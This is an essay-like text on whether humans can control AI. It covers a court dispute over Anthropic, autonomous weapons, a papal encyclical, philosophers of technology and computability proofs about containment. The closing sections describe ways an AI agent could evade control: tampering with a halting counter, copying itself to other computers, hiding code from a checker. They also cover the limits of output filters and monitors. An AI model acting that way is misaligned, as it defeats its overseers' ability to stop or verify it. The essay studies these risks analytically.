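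Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force unless Anthropic prevails.

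Both sides had a reasonable concern about control. An officer who cannot predict whether a system will carry out a lawful order does not fully control it. But a model that carries out every order may still mistake a bus for a truck, and removing the restriction would not make it better at telling them apart. The dispute also exposes a difficulty for tracing, because the people who know most about a model's limits work for its developer, while the people who would answer for a strike work for the military. Excluding the developer settles who gives the orders but leaves the officers without the developer's knowledge.

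### Systems nobody can read, at speeds nobody can follow

A deeper objection is that learned systems, including models like Claude, cannot satisfy either the tracking or the tracing condition. Nobody can reliably tell why such a model classified one shape as a truck and another as a bus, so engineers may be unable to show that it tracks trucks rather than an incidental feature, such as snow in the background. If they cannot, it is hard to see who understands the system well enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

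Speed makes human control even harder. In *Is human control over AI even possible?*, Giesea cites the fighter pilot John Boyd, who described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The pilot who completes the loop faster wins. If machines complete it in milliseconds, a side that waits for humans to reflect will lose.

On the first point, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that tracking concerns behaviour and does not require readable reasons. They allow for probabilistic systems, provided people set a minimum reliability. Engineers who suspect the wolf classifier of relying on snow can test it on huskies in snow. But testers can check only the differences they think of, and an enemy will look for the ones they missed. In 2018 the two philosophers judged that existing robots could not track the relevant reasons on a crowded battlefield, where a weapon might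 have to tell a civilian from one who had apparently taken up arms.

Another reply is to restrict where, when and against what the weapon operates. Article 36 argued in 2016 that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer mission always mean less control. Suppose one civilian vehicle an hour enters each square kilometre, and a drone wrongly attacks one in 50 of those it encounters. If the drone searches 10 square kilometres for 10 hours, it will encounter about 100 civilian vehicles and wrongly attack about two. Limiting it to one square kilometre for six minutes would reduce this to about one wrongful attack in 500 missions.

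A thousand of these short missions would still produce about two wrongful strikes, so the limits alone only spread the errors out. They help mainly by letting a person use what she knows. She can look at one stretch of road, see army trucks and no buses, and send the drone before the scene changes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that self-driving cars could have separate lanes if they cannot deal safely with cyclists. Designing for tracking can mean simplifying the surroundings as well as improving the machine.

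The same limits answer part of the objection from speed. The ship's crew cannot interfere once the gun starts firing, but they have already decided what it may fire at, and little is likely to change in a few seconds. Deciding in advance works much less well for an attack on a house, where someone has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Article 36 argued in 2013 that no formula determines when such harm is excessive, and that the law requires a person to make a moral judgment. If so, faster or more accurate machines would not remove the need to wait for that judgment. The Red Cross similarly proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restricting the rest.

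A state could adopt these limits now, without a technical breakthrough. But it would have to forgo some targets and act more slowly, and its enemies might not accept the same limits. Control over autonomous weapons is therefore possible in principle for narrow tasks, though armies may give it up when they expect to fight opponents who already have.

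## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical and the argument that technology is not a mere tool

Officers who limit where a drone may fly and recruiters who check an AI's ranking treat AI as a tool and try to use it well. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV argued that good use is sometimes not enough, because the fault is already in the tool. Some twentieth-century thinkers had gone further, arguing that modern technology shapes what its users notice and want, so people who try to master it misunderstand their situation. Both arguments deny that technology is a mere tool, but Leo's leads to a demand for more control, while the earlier argument mostly does not.

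### From bad use to bad design

Leo made his argument in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, a formal letter in which a pope offers guidance on moral, social and theological questions. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on workers in the industrial age. The date suits his belief, described in a National Catholic Reporter commentary, that AI will change life as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

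In part of the letter, Leo warns against fully delegating decisions about jobs, credit, public services and reputations to automated systems. Quoting his predecessor Francis, he says these systems lack compassion, mercy, forgiveness and the hope that people can change. He also thinks they cannot bear responsibility for consequences. A bank clerk who lets software refuse a loan is therefore still responsible for the decision, even though she has stopped exercising that responsibility.

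A more attentive clerk might solve that problem. But Leo also considers systems that treat some lives as less worthy, or exclude people with no possibility of appeal. Such a system, he writes, is "not merely a tool 'to be used well'", because it has already introduced criteria that contradict human dignity. His reasoning seems to be that these criteria come from the system's design and data, so a user who sees only the results cannot change them by being careful. On that reasoning, if the criteria are unjust, somebody has to change the design or stop using the system.

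Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and 100 of them once took several years off to raise children. The firm's software learned from past hiring, in which managers marked such people down, so it does the same, and it sends the recruiter only the top 50 files. About five of those 50 applicants would have had a career break without the penalty, but now none do. However carefully the recruiter reads the files, she cannot find the missing five, and nothing she sees looks wrong.

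Someone who believes that tools are neutral can reply that this software is defective and that a repaired version would be neutral. But the repaired version would still need some standard for a good applicant. It might favour long experience, high test scores or steady promotion, and each of these would help some people and hurt others. The reply is more convincing for a pocket calculator than for a system designed to judge people.

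Leo's claim is also narrower than the slogan suggests, because it concerns systems with unjust criteria, not AI as such. The National Catholic Reporter commentary makes a fundamental design flaw sound inescapable by comparing it to original sin. The recruiter cannot escape the flaw, but an engineer can look for the penalty and remove it. She may have to check the data as well as the code, because the software could penalise parents without anyone at the company having decided that it should. Leo asks for this kind of inspection when he calls on people to examine the vision of the human person contained in a system's data and models.

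Leo calls for robust laws, independent oversight, informed users, politicians who do not abdicate their responsibility and, at times, slower adoption of AI. These measures would add more human control, which designers and regulators would exercise before the system reaches a recruiter. On his account, society may still be able to control an unjust system even though its user, in practice, cannot.

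Whether society will do so is less certain. Leo writes that large economic and technological actors set the conditions for access to digital life and can evade public oversight, and he wants to "disarm" AI by ending the race for ever more powerful algorithms. Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish, in *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical*, report that Christopher Olah, an Anthropic cofounder, spoke beside him at the launch and acknowledged that companies like his face "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". Moral guidance may help an executive recognise the right thing, but it does not remove those incentives. Leo depends on governments to do that by passing the laws he recommends.

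### What a critic says the Pope missed

In *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, published in First Things, a Catholic writer based in Silicon Valley argues that Leo sidestepped AI's biggest challenge, the arrival of a digital "other" that is not sentient in the human sense but can manipulate people better than any human could. The writer praises Leo for stating clearly that AI only imitates certain functions of human intelligence. But in the encyclical's next paragraph, Leo allows that imitations of advice, empathy, friendship and even love can be "at times genuinely helpful". The writer thinks this is badly wrong, given reports of users whose attachment to chatbots ended in psychosis, self-harm or suicide.

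This harder problem can arise even when the machine stays under its operators' control. Suppose a lonely man talks to a companion chatbot every evening. He knows it is a program, it works as its maker intended, and he can close it whenever he likes. Over a year he stops calling his friends because the chatbot is easier company. A stop button does not help him because he does not want to press it, and a reminder that he is talking to a machine does not help because he already knows that.

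The charge that Leo sidestepped this is too strong. He wrote that the main danger of simulated friendship is that people gradually lose the desire for human connection, rather than that they mistake it for the real thing. That describes the man with the chatbot rather well. For a solution, the critic turns from the use of AI to its design, as Leo did, and quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who wants developers to remove the illusion of consciousness from their products. They disagree largely about which design faults matter most, because the critic regards biased data and the low pay of data workers as real but secondary.

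The critic's more damaging complaint is that Silicon Valley moves far too quickly for the patient encounter and shared discernment Leo favours. If a commission takes two years to agree on a standard for companion chatbots, companies may have replaced their products several times by then. A general rule, such as a ban on chatbots that claim to have feelings, could outlast several generations of products. But somebody would have to enforce it against firms that profit from their users' attachment.

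### Heidegger on the wish to master technology

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger would have objected to the encyclical for a different reason. He thought that people who regard technology as a means always end up wanting to get it "spiritually in hand", which fairly describes what Leo is trying to do. Heidegger set out his view in a lecture in Munich in November 1953, which was published the following year, according to Philosophy Now's *Heidegger and Faulkner Against Modern Technology*.

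In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger called it correct to define technology, even a jet aircraft, as a human activity and a means to an end, but he did not think this definition reached technology's essence. He argued that technology is also a way of "revealing", meaning a way in which things show themselves to people as one sort of thing and not another. An old wooden bridge simply joins the banks of the Rhine, whereas a hydroelectric plant makes the river appear as a supplier of water power. Heidegger added that even as scenery, the Rhine is now something that the vacation industry orders up for tour groups.

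Heidegger called things that appear as stock on call for further use "standing-reserve". He called the outlook in which everything appears as stock *Gestell*, translated as "enframing". It applies to people too, as the phrase "human resources" suggests. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) gives the example of people taking vacations to "recharge" so that they can be more productive when they return.

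Set out as premises and a conclusion, Heidegger's argument about mastery runs roughly like this:

1. People who think of technology only as a means will try to master it, and will try harder as it seems to slip from their control.
2. To master something is to regulate and secure it, so that it stands ready for use.
3. Regulating and securing things as stock is what enframing consists of.
4. Enframing is the real danger, because it drives out other ways of seeing the world and in the end presents people themselves as stock.
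5. So more mastery cannot remove the danger, and the attempt keeps people within it.

This argument is mostly about the desire for control and says little about losing it. Heidegger mentions that technology threatens to slip away, but he does not try to show that it will. He wrote that the threat does not come in the first instance from lethal machines, and that there is "no demonry of technology". A company might have AI agents that obey every instruction and pass every safety test, and use them to plan each minute of its warehouse workers' day, including how long they may talk to one another. An engineer who worries about rogue agents would count this as a success, but for Heidegger it would be enframing at its most complete. His argument therefore does not support people who cite him to show that AI will escape human control. If he is right, control may well be possible, but it should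 not be the aim.

His conclusion also applies only to enframing. Even if mastery can't solve that problem, it may still solve many others. A car's brakes come from the same outlook as its engine, but they still stop the car. An audit that finds the hidden penalty against parents treats applicants as data, much as the ranking software does, but the five missing applicants get their interviews because of it.

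Not all control is mastery in Heidegger's sense, so his argument against mastery leaves room for another kind of control. He contrasts mechanised agriculture with the work of a peasant who sows grain, leaves it to the forces of growth and watches over it. The peasant often gets the harvest he wants, so he has some control over his field. A teacher who wants her pupils to think for themselves has similar control, because regulating their every thought would defeat her purpose.

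The historical contrast behind the argument is weaker than it looks. Heidegger wrote that an old windmill, unlike a coal mine, does not unlock energy in order to store it. But medieval millers dammed streams to store water for their wheels, and this seems to be what disturbs him about the power plant on the Rhine. He could answer that he was describing the outlook of a whole age, not single devices, but then it is hard to know what evidence would show that an age has this outlook or has started to lose it.

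Heidegger denied that technology follows a course nobody can change, though critics often call him a determinist. He wrote that the process that brings people into enframing is "never a fate that compels", and he rejected both pushing on blindly with technology and cursing it as the devil's work. But the freedom he had in mind is a freedom to understand, and perhaps to see things differently through art. He also wrote that "human activity can never directly counter this danger". He offers little help to people deciding which machines to build, or whether to build any.

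### Ellul on the most efficient method

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, in *The Technological Society* (1954), gave a more direct reason to think that people lose control. He wrote about technique, which he defined as "the totality of methods, rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of activity (quoted in the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique*). Both a recruitment procedure and the software that carries it out are technique by this definition.

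Ellul thought that efficiency had once been only one consideration among several. The great sword of sixteenth-century Swiss soldiers had at least nine forms, because smiths followed their own habits and tastes. In the nineteenth century, manufacturers put cast-iron flowers on sewing machines and engraved bulls' heads on the first tractors. They soon stopped because the ornaments were wasteful and, on some machines, could throw a wheel out of balance. Ellul thought that people now treat moral ideas much like these ornaments, attaching them to economic and political methods and dropping them when they get in the way.

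His argument can be put in these steps:

1. For any task, people can compare methods by their efficiency and find the best one.
2. Modern institutions do not let beauty, custom or morality override that comparison for long.
3. The comparison therefore settles the matter, and whoever appears to choose only ratifies the result.
4. New methods bring problems that call for further methods, as cars brought congestion and pollution, and engineers answered with traffic lights and exhaust filters.
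5. So technique as a whole develops by its own logic, and people adapt to it.

Many managers would recognise the third step. Suppose a consultant tells the head of recruitment that software can screen applicants at a tenth of the present cost. She can sign the contract or refuse and explain why to the board, but she has little choice if the board regards every reason except cost as sentiment.

But which method is most efficient depends on its purpose. Ellul himself points out that a tank for the mountains needs a different form from a tank for rice paddies. Similarly, one screening system may be best at cutting the cost of each hire, while another is best at finding people who stay for five years. The board can't choose between those aims by calculation, and it has chosen one even if it never raised the question.

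The claim that nothing overrides efficiency for long is more plausible, but competition seems to explain much of why efficiency wins. As with the job platforms and their reviewers, a law binding every firm could remove much of the pressure. Technique may only appear to follow its own logic because many people are acting under that pressure. Each of them may still be unable to resist alone, so control fails here under competition, but it is still possible in principle.

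Ellul's own history also counts against a strict reading of his thesis. He argued that European society held technique back for centuries. People believed that nobody should tamper with the natural order, and they judged novelties by moral standards, usually unfavourably. Guilds, families and other close groups gave their members enough security to do without innovation. Technique took off when these beliefs and groups weakened, helped by population growth and a changing economy. If this history is right, societies can restrain technique under some conditions, and an encyclical might be an attempt to restore one of those conditions. But Ellul notes that one of the old restraints, belief in a natural hierarchy, also kept the lower classes submissive and stood in the way of conveniences that would have made their lives easier.

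### Winner on ends that change to fit the means

Langdon Winner took up Ellul's theme in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and gave it a more easily observed mechanism, which he called "reverse adaptation". Large technical systems work well only under certain conditions, and people who depend on a system need it to work well. When their aims don't suit the system, they therefore tend to adjust the aims, so a system meant to serve their purposes helps decide what those purposes are.

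Suppose an engineering firm buys ranking software to find inventive people. The software works best when applicants describe themselves in standard phrases, so the firm uses those phrases in its advertisements and applicants learn to use them in their replies. The older recruiters, who could recognise talent in an odd career, retire, and the firm doesn't replace them. After ten years the managers say they want candidates with high match scores, although nobody ordered this change and the software always followed its instructions.

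The firm seems to be in control, since it reliably hires the high scorers it intends to hire. But control also depends on being able to change goals later, as Chin and colleagues pointed out. If the managers wanted inventive oddballs again, they might need years to train recruiters who can spot them. In that case, the firm has lost some control over its hiring even though every hire goes to plan.

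However, people do not always lose out when a technology changes their aims. Many people who got a telephone for emergencies soon wanted to chat with their friends, and few would want to lose that desire. The change is troubling when people give up an aim because the system cannot serve it, and would object if they noticed. Winner showed how dependence on a system can lead to this, but not that it must or how often it does.

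### Technologies that people refused or reshaped

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg agreed with Winner that technology is not neutral but denied that it has a single logic. In *Questioning Technology* (1999), he argued that several designs can usually do the same job, and that the choice among them depends not only on engineering but also on the interests and values of the people with influence over the design. If so, other people can gain influence and get a different design. On this view, Heidegger's mistake was to treat all modern technology as one thing, which left him with no reason to prefer a good modern design to a bad one.

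One of Feenberg's examples is the steamboat boiler. In the first half of the nineteenth century, exploding boilers killed thousands of people in the United States while owners resisted costly safety rules. Congress imposed effective rules in 1852, and manufacturers built stronger boilers. Nobody now calls a boiler inefficient for having walls thick enough to hold the steam. Safety has become part of what people mean by a working boiler, which is hard to explain if efficiency is a fixed standard that overrides all others.

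Users can also reshape a technology without legislation. In the 1980s, the French telephone company gave households a terminal called the Minitel to look up information. Users turned it into a way to send one another messages, often flirtatious ones, and the company adapted.

Societies have also refused some technologies outright. Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but in 1978 its voters narrowly decided not to switch it on. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before armies had started using them.

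These cases refute the bluntest version of the autonomy thesis. According to EBSCO's summary of Ellul, people are powerless before technique and can only go ahead, but the Austrians did not. A more careful version survives, at least for now. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, explains that Ellul thought technique had outgrown human control even if people could govern individual technologies. He could point out that the Austrians still wanted electricity and got it from other power stations.

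This reply preserves Ellul's thesis but weakens it. If neither refusing a technology nor redesigning it counts as evidence against the thesis, then the thesis implies very little about whether people can control any particular technology, including AI. At a conference that discussed an essay by Ellul, Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, suggested that Ellul's notion of technique was too broad. The Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of the essay but said that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster".

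Ellul was more careful in a later book, *The Technological System*, where he warned that the technical structure is "not alive in any way" and cannot function without trained, responsible people who don't strike or sabotage it. This dependence gives people power over the system, which AI agents could weaken by taking over work that people might otherwise refuse to do.

Evan Zimmerman (2026) gives the most optimistic recent reply to the determinists, in *Palladium* magazine. Zimmerman, who founded a venture capital firm and cofounded an AI startup, concedes that inventions build on earlier inventions and that technology changes which choices people have. But he denies that technology's path is fixed. The writer Kevin Kelly had compared technology to an evolving organism, and Zimmerman replies, following the biologist Jerry Coyne, that evolution itself depends on chance. He concludes that people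 control their own fate because they can always build something new. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject determinism, but as part of their argument for ordinary regulation.

Zimmerman's conclusion does not follow from his premise. The evolution of the horse depended on countless accidents, and nobody was in charge of it. Many futures for AI might likewise be possible without anyone being able to choose among them. His legend of a Japanese swordsmith who made a peaceful sword has the same weakness, because the smith controls his own sword but not what other smiths make.

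Zimmerman also overstates Heidegger's determinism. He takes the phrase "never a human handiwork" to describe the logging industry, but Heidegger applied it to the way things show themselves to people. Heidegger granted that people drive technology forward.

Feenberg's position holds up better because it makes control depend on whether the right people have a say. That condition may be hard to meet for AI. The steamboat rules took decades and many deaths, even though everyone could see a boiler explode. When a ranking system marks down an applicant, she and the people who could help her may never know. Minitel users could experiment because they had the terminal at home, whereas applicants have no access to the software that ranks them. Developers also do not choose every property of a learned system, so even a democratic decision about its design may not produce the system people voted for.

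### What these arguments ask people to do

Among recent writers on AI, the philosopher Iain Thomson draws most directly on Heidegger. In *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), he thinks that the alarm about AI gives people something profoundly important to think about, but that they can recognise it only if they step back, at least briefly, from the growing demand to stop these technologies or control them before it is too late. He sees promise in technology as well as danger, and he hopes for a freer relation to it.

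How sensible this is depends on how urgent the danger is. If an AI agent is copying records out of a hospital's network, the engineer on duty should cut the connection and reflect afterwards. A health ministry considering whether every clinic needs such agents has more time, and a hurried answer could do harm. Thomson's "at least briefly" suggests that he would not object to the engineer acting first.

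Heidegger later used the word *Gelassenheit*, or "releasement", for an attitude of using technical things while remaining ready to leave them alone. Philosophers who apply the idea to AI suggest asking, before adopting a system, whether it presents people mainly as scores and risks, whether it leaves room for judgment about what the data do not capture, and whether the institution should accept, change or refuse it. A hospital might accept software that helps a doctor read scans but leaves the interpretation to her. An employer might reject fully automatic ranking of applicants, and a city might decline a surveillance system even though it works.

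These questions are useful, but they will not settle hard cases. Two conscientious committees could ask all of them about the same ranking system and reach opposite answers. The advice also depends on people having some control, which it appears to play down. A city can refuse surveillance cameras only if it has the authority to do so, and an employer can reject automatic ranking only if it can survive without it. Releasement may free people from the urge to master everything, but they still need enough control to steer a system or stop it. Campaigners for a moratorium on superintelligence are asking for this kind of refusal on a much larger scale.

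Winner made a more practical proposal, that people disconnect parts of the technical systems they rely on for a time to find out how dependent they have become. The engineering firm could switch off its ranking software for one month a year and have its staff read the applications themselves. It would learn whether it could still give up the software, and if the staff couldn't cope, some of the recruiters who could train the others would still be there.

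A firm whose rivals skip the exercise may decide that it can't spare the month. Some systems, such as those that balance a power grid from second to second, are too risky to switch off for practice, so operators would have to rehearse on a simulation. Operators would also learn little from the exercise about an AI agent that could keep running after someone switched it off.

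## The proofs that containment cannot be guaranteed

An operator who isn't sure she could stop an AI agent might prefer to check it before it runs. If a reliable test could tell her whether an agent would ever do harm, she could run the harmless ones and delete the rest. Some computer scientists argue that such a test is mathematically impossible. They conclude that nobody can guarantee containment, which means limiting or stopping an AI system's actions so that it doesn't cause harm.

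The basic theorems are not in doubt. The dispute is about how much they imply for a machine that someone might actually build.

### Questions no procedure answers for every program

A program may finish its work and stop, or it may run forever, for instance because a mistake traps it in a loop. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, which will happen. Running the program and waiting is not enough, because a program still running after a year may stop tomorrow or never.

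In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops. Suppose a checker always reports correctly whether a program stops. Someone could then build the checker into a new program called Contrary, which runs the checker on Contrary's code and does the opposite of what the checker reports. Contrary loops forever if the checker reports that it stops, and stops if the checker reports that it runs forever. The report is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

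In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) compare the checker to a library catalogue that lists whether each book's author will write a sequel. One author looks up her own book's entry and does the opposite of what it says.

A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly for every possible program. Many individual cases may still be easy, such as whether a program that only prints "hello" will stop.

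Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, extends this result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 1,000 lines, which anyone can answer by counting. But no procedure can determine for all programs whether they will ever print the letter X. The same is true of whether a program will ever harm someone, if "harm" has a precise definition.

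### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, gave a direct proof about harm, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021. They were generous to the people trying to contain the machine, and supposed that someone had already written down perfectly reliable rules for keeping people safe. Containment in their sense then needs a procedure that takes any program and input and reports correctly whether running it would harm people. Their proof that no such procedure exists goes like this:

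1. Suppose the harm-checking procedure exists.
2. Take any program and input, and build a larger program around them. The larger program first runs the original one in isolation, where it can't affect anybody, and then carries out a harmful act.
3. If the original program stops, the larger one goes on to do harm. If the original runs forever, the larger one never reaches the harmful act.
4. The larger program therefore does harm exactly when the original one stops.
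5. Anyone could now find out whether the original program stops by running the harm-checking procedure on the larger one. This would work for every program, so it would solve the halting problem.
6. Nothing solves the halting problem, so the harm-checking procedure cannot exist.

For example, the original program might search the whole numbers for one with a certain property, and the larger program might release poison gas if the search succeeds. To show that the larger program is harmless, a checker would have to show that no such number exists. Checking every program for harm would therefore mean settling every mathematical question of this form.

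To apply the theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program that an all-purpose computer can run, and that it has at least one harmful act available. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they also hold for a clerk, or for a laptop with enough memory that is connected to a gas valve. The paper itself quotes Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". Banks employ clerks even though no procedure can determine, for every possible set of instructions, whether a clerk who followed them would do harm.

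The proof does not depend on how intelligent the machine is, so it cannot show that control fails once machines become much more capable than people. Alfonseca and colleagues partly concede this. They note that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee, and are confident for practical purposes that opening a phone app won't lead to nuclear war, though they cannot prove it. They doubt that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence that keeps learning, but say computability theory cannot settle that question.

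### Checking one program, or refusing to run it

Melo and colleagues argue that these theorems only rule out a procedure that works for any arbitrary program. A builder needs to check only the program she wants to run, and she can design it to be easier to check.

Studying programs individually can sometimes settle whether even very difficult ones ever stop. To illustrate how hard containment is, Alfonseca and colleagues used the "busy beaver", the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, out of all the simple programs of a given size that eventually stop. The busy beaver with five internal states stops after 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved whether about 40 other programs of that size ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, using different methods for different kinds of program.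 The proof did not provide a general procedure for the halting problem, since none can exist. It also left the six-state programs unsettled, so a proof for one size gives no assurance about the next.

A cautious checker can also avoid the theorem's limit, because it may return "I can't tell" and blocks any program it cannot verify. Suppose an operator has 1,000 programs, of which 10 are harmful, and the checker can prove 300 of them harmless. She runs only those 300, so no harmful program runs, but she loses the use of 690 harmless ones. This doesn't contradict the proof, because Alfonseca and colleagues count a program as containable only if the control strategy also lets it act whenever it is harmless.

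The Linux operating system already uses a checker of this kind for small programs that users want to run inside its core. The checker rejects any program it cannot show will finish and stay within its permitted memory. Researchers have found bugs in the checker, so even this check is not an absolute guarantee.

Rejecting programs that cannot be proved safe may be a major disadvantage, especially if rivals run them unchecked. A strict checker would reject all of today's large AI models, because nobody can prove that such a model will never help someone build a weapon.

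Alfonseca and colleagues argue that builders of superintelligence can't keep to programs they can verify, as engineers do for tasks such as train scheduling. Formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is feasible for those tasks. But to help with epidemics or climate change, a superintelligence would need an all-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, because the "hello" program is also written in an all-purpose language. The argument from the state of the world is stronger, because nobody can list everything that a machine working on epidemics might encounter, whereas a timetable program handles a limited list of trains.

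### Machines that always stop

Melo and colleagues propose AI designs that always halt. Many neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, already halt when producing a single output because they perform a fixed number of additions and multiplications. If the inputs also have a fixed length, an engineer could in principle check the output for every input.

In practice she could not, because an input of 300 bits, or about 38 characters of plain text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Real computers have limited memory, which makes every question about them decidable in theory, but this doesn't help much because a computer with a million bits of memory has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states.

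The paper's more practical proposal is a filter. A second program, the judge, inspects each output before it leaves the system and replaces any it rejects with a safe standard reply. Suppose hospital software recommends drug doses. The judge passes any dose below the limit for the patient's weight and otherwise sends the message "Ask the pharmacist". If the software always produces an output and the judge works as specified, no dose above the limit gets through, however strange the software's reasoning was.

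The guarantee is only as good as the judge's rule. A dose limit is easy to write down, but a rule for judging the design of a new virus-based therapy would have to specify in advance every way the design might be dangerous. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. They compare their filter to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block harmful outputs, but those classifiers learn from data, so there is no proof that they catch everything.

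Agents cause a further problem because a series of acceptable outputs can add up to an unacceptable result. If a filter blocks only payments above $1,000, an agent that runs without limit can make 500 payments of $900 and spend $450,000. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. If the agent had to stop after 20 of these payments, it would spend only $18,000. The counter gives people real control over the agent without requiring them to understand it.

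But stopping the agent does not undo what it has done. One email can leak a hospital's records, and a program the agent has copied to another computer may keep running after the counter reaches its limit. An agent might also tamper with the counter to avoid being stopped. The paper says that guaranteed halting does not amount to alignment. Such a guarantee lets engineers check safety in theory, and sometimes in practice.

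### Gödel, Turing and a crowd of competing agents

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues make a more recent version of the impossibility argument in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in April 2026. They draw on Turing's work and on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent mathematical system rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They argue that an AI system general enough to match human intelligence would be rich enough for these limits to apply, so some of its behaviour would be unpredictable. A second system built to control it would face the same limits, and so would a third built to control the second.

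The proof in Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues' *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* has much the same form as the proof about harm. It describes an AI agent that runs an arbitrary program internally and settles on a constant output only if that program stops. A procedure that could tell whether any given agent's outputs will ever settle would therefore solve the halting problem. They then add that steering an AI system is "equally impossible for exactly the same reason". This does not follow, because an engineer who cannot predict whether an agent's outputs will settle can still make them settle by adding a timer that fixes the output after an hour.

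The proposed remedy is to give up on perfect alignment and encourage many AI agents with different aims to compete, with no central controller. The hope is that the agents closest to human interests will restrain the others. According to the supplement, the chance of *all* the agents becoming harmful falls exponentially as their number grows, if their objectives are independent. If ten independent agents each have a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in 10 billion.

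However, the chance that *at least one* of the ten becomes harmful is 65%. Diversity helps if the other nine can stop it, but ten agents are much more dangerous than one if a single agent can do irreparable damage before the others react. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since agents trained on similar data may share the same faults.

In the paper's experiment, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had language models debate ten ethical topics and analysed 1,029 comments. A human expert argued against human-centred values in the debates among proprietary models. In the debates among open models, which anyone can download and modify, two of the models had instructions to provoke the others. The proprietary models mostly kept their positions, whereas the open ones changed theirs often and produced a wider range of views. The experiment does not test whether some agents can restrain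 others.

The paper interprets this variety as resilience. But a model that a provocateur can easily talk out of its position may be just as easy to talk into something harmful, and the paper reports that the provocateurs made the open models' positions riskier on topics such as euthanasia. The two groups also faced different sources of provocation, so the results don't isolate the effect of openness. In King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, the senior author Hector Zenil says the work shows that agents can influence one another without central control. The debates support that modest claim but provide little evidence about whether such influence would protect anyone.

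### Yampolskiy's broader case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, uses undecidability as one argument among several. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He grants that people can fully verify a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe. His conclusion concerns the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself.

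Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control by imagining a passenger who tells her self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that she probably wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes her to the gym because exercise would do her good. He argues that none of the four can guarantee both safety and control. Explicit control is dangerous, delegated control puts the car in charge, and the other two trade some safety for some control.

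Part of his proof is the paradox that an explicitly controlled AI system cannot obey the order "Disobey!", because obeying it would mean disobeying it. This is true but harmless, since an employee cannot obey that order either, and her manager loses nothing as a result.

His argument about the other types is more interesting, but it depends on his demand for 100% certainty. A passenger has control, in the sense of getting the outcome she intends, if she reaches the rest stop she wanted and could have told the car to pull over sooner. Yampolskiy also claims that a superintelligent adviser would have to hold different values from ours to be of much use. But a doctor can share all her patient's values and still be useful, because she knows more about medicine.

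The strongest part of his case concerns explaining, predicting and verifying what advanced systems do. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he described a neural network as a huge table of numbers. A researcher may find that one cell becomes active when the network processes a face, but this doesn't explain how the whole network reaches a decision. Without such an explanation, it is hard to predict what the system will do in a new situation, and without a prediction, testers don't know what to test. They can check that flight-booking software never chooses a departure later than the date the traveller must arrive. But if a system invents new physics, he asked, how could anyone guarantee that its inventions would be harmless?

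People can sometimes predict a result without predicting the steps. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can't foresee its moves, but she can be fairly sure she will lose. In the same way, people might trust an AI scientist to produce safe drugs without following its reasoning, if they had good evidence of its goals. That evidence is hard to get, and it may get harder. Yampolskiy said in The Great Simplification interview that testing used to come before any danger, but a sufficiently capable system may already be dangerous while its developers are testing it.

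Systems that change themselves are even harder to verify. *Designing for perpetual control* quotes Yampolskiy on software that keeps "learning, changing, rewriting code indefinitely". A proof about one version may not cover later ones. Builders could require every new version to pass the same check before it runs, which would preserve the guarantee as long as nothing escapes the check. But Koçak and colleagues paraphrase Yampolskiy as arguing that a self-modifying system could store parts of its code where the checker can't reach them.

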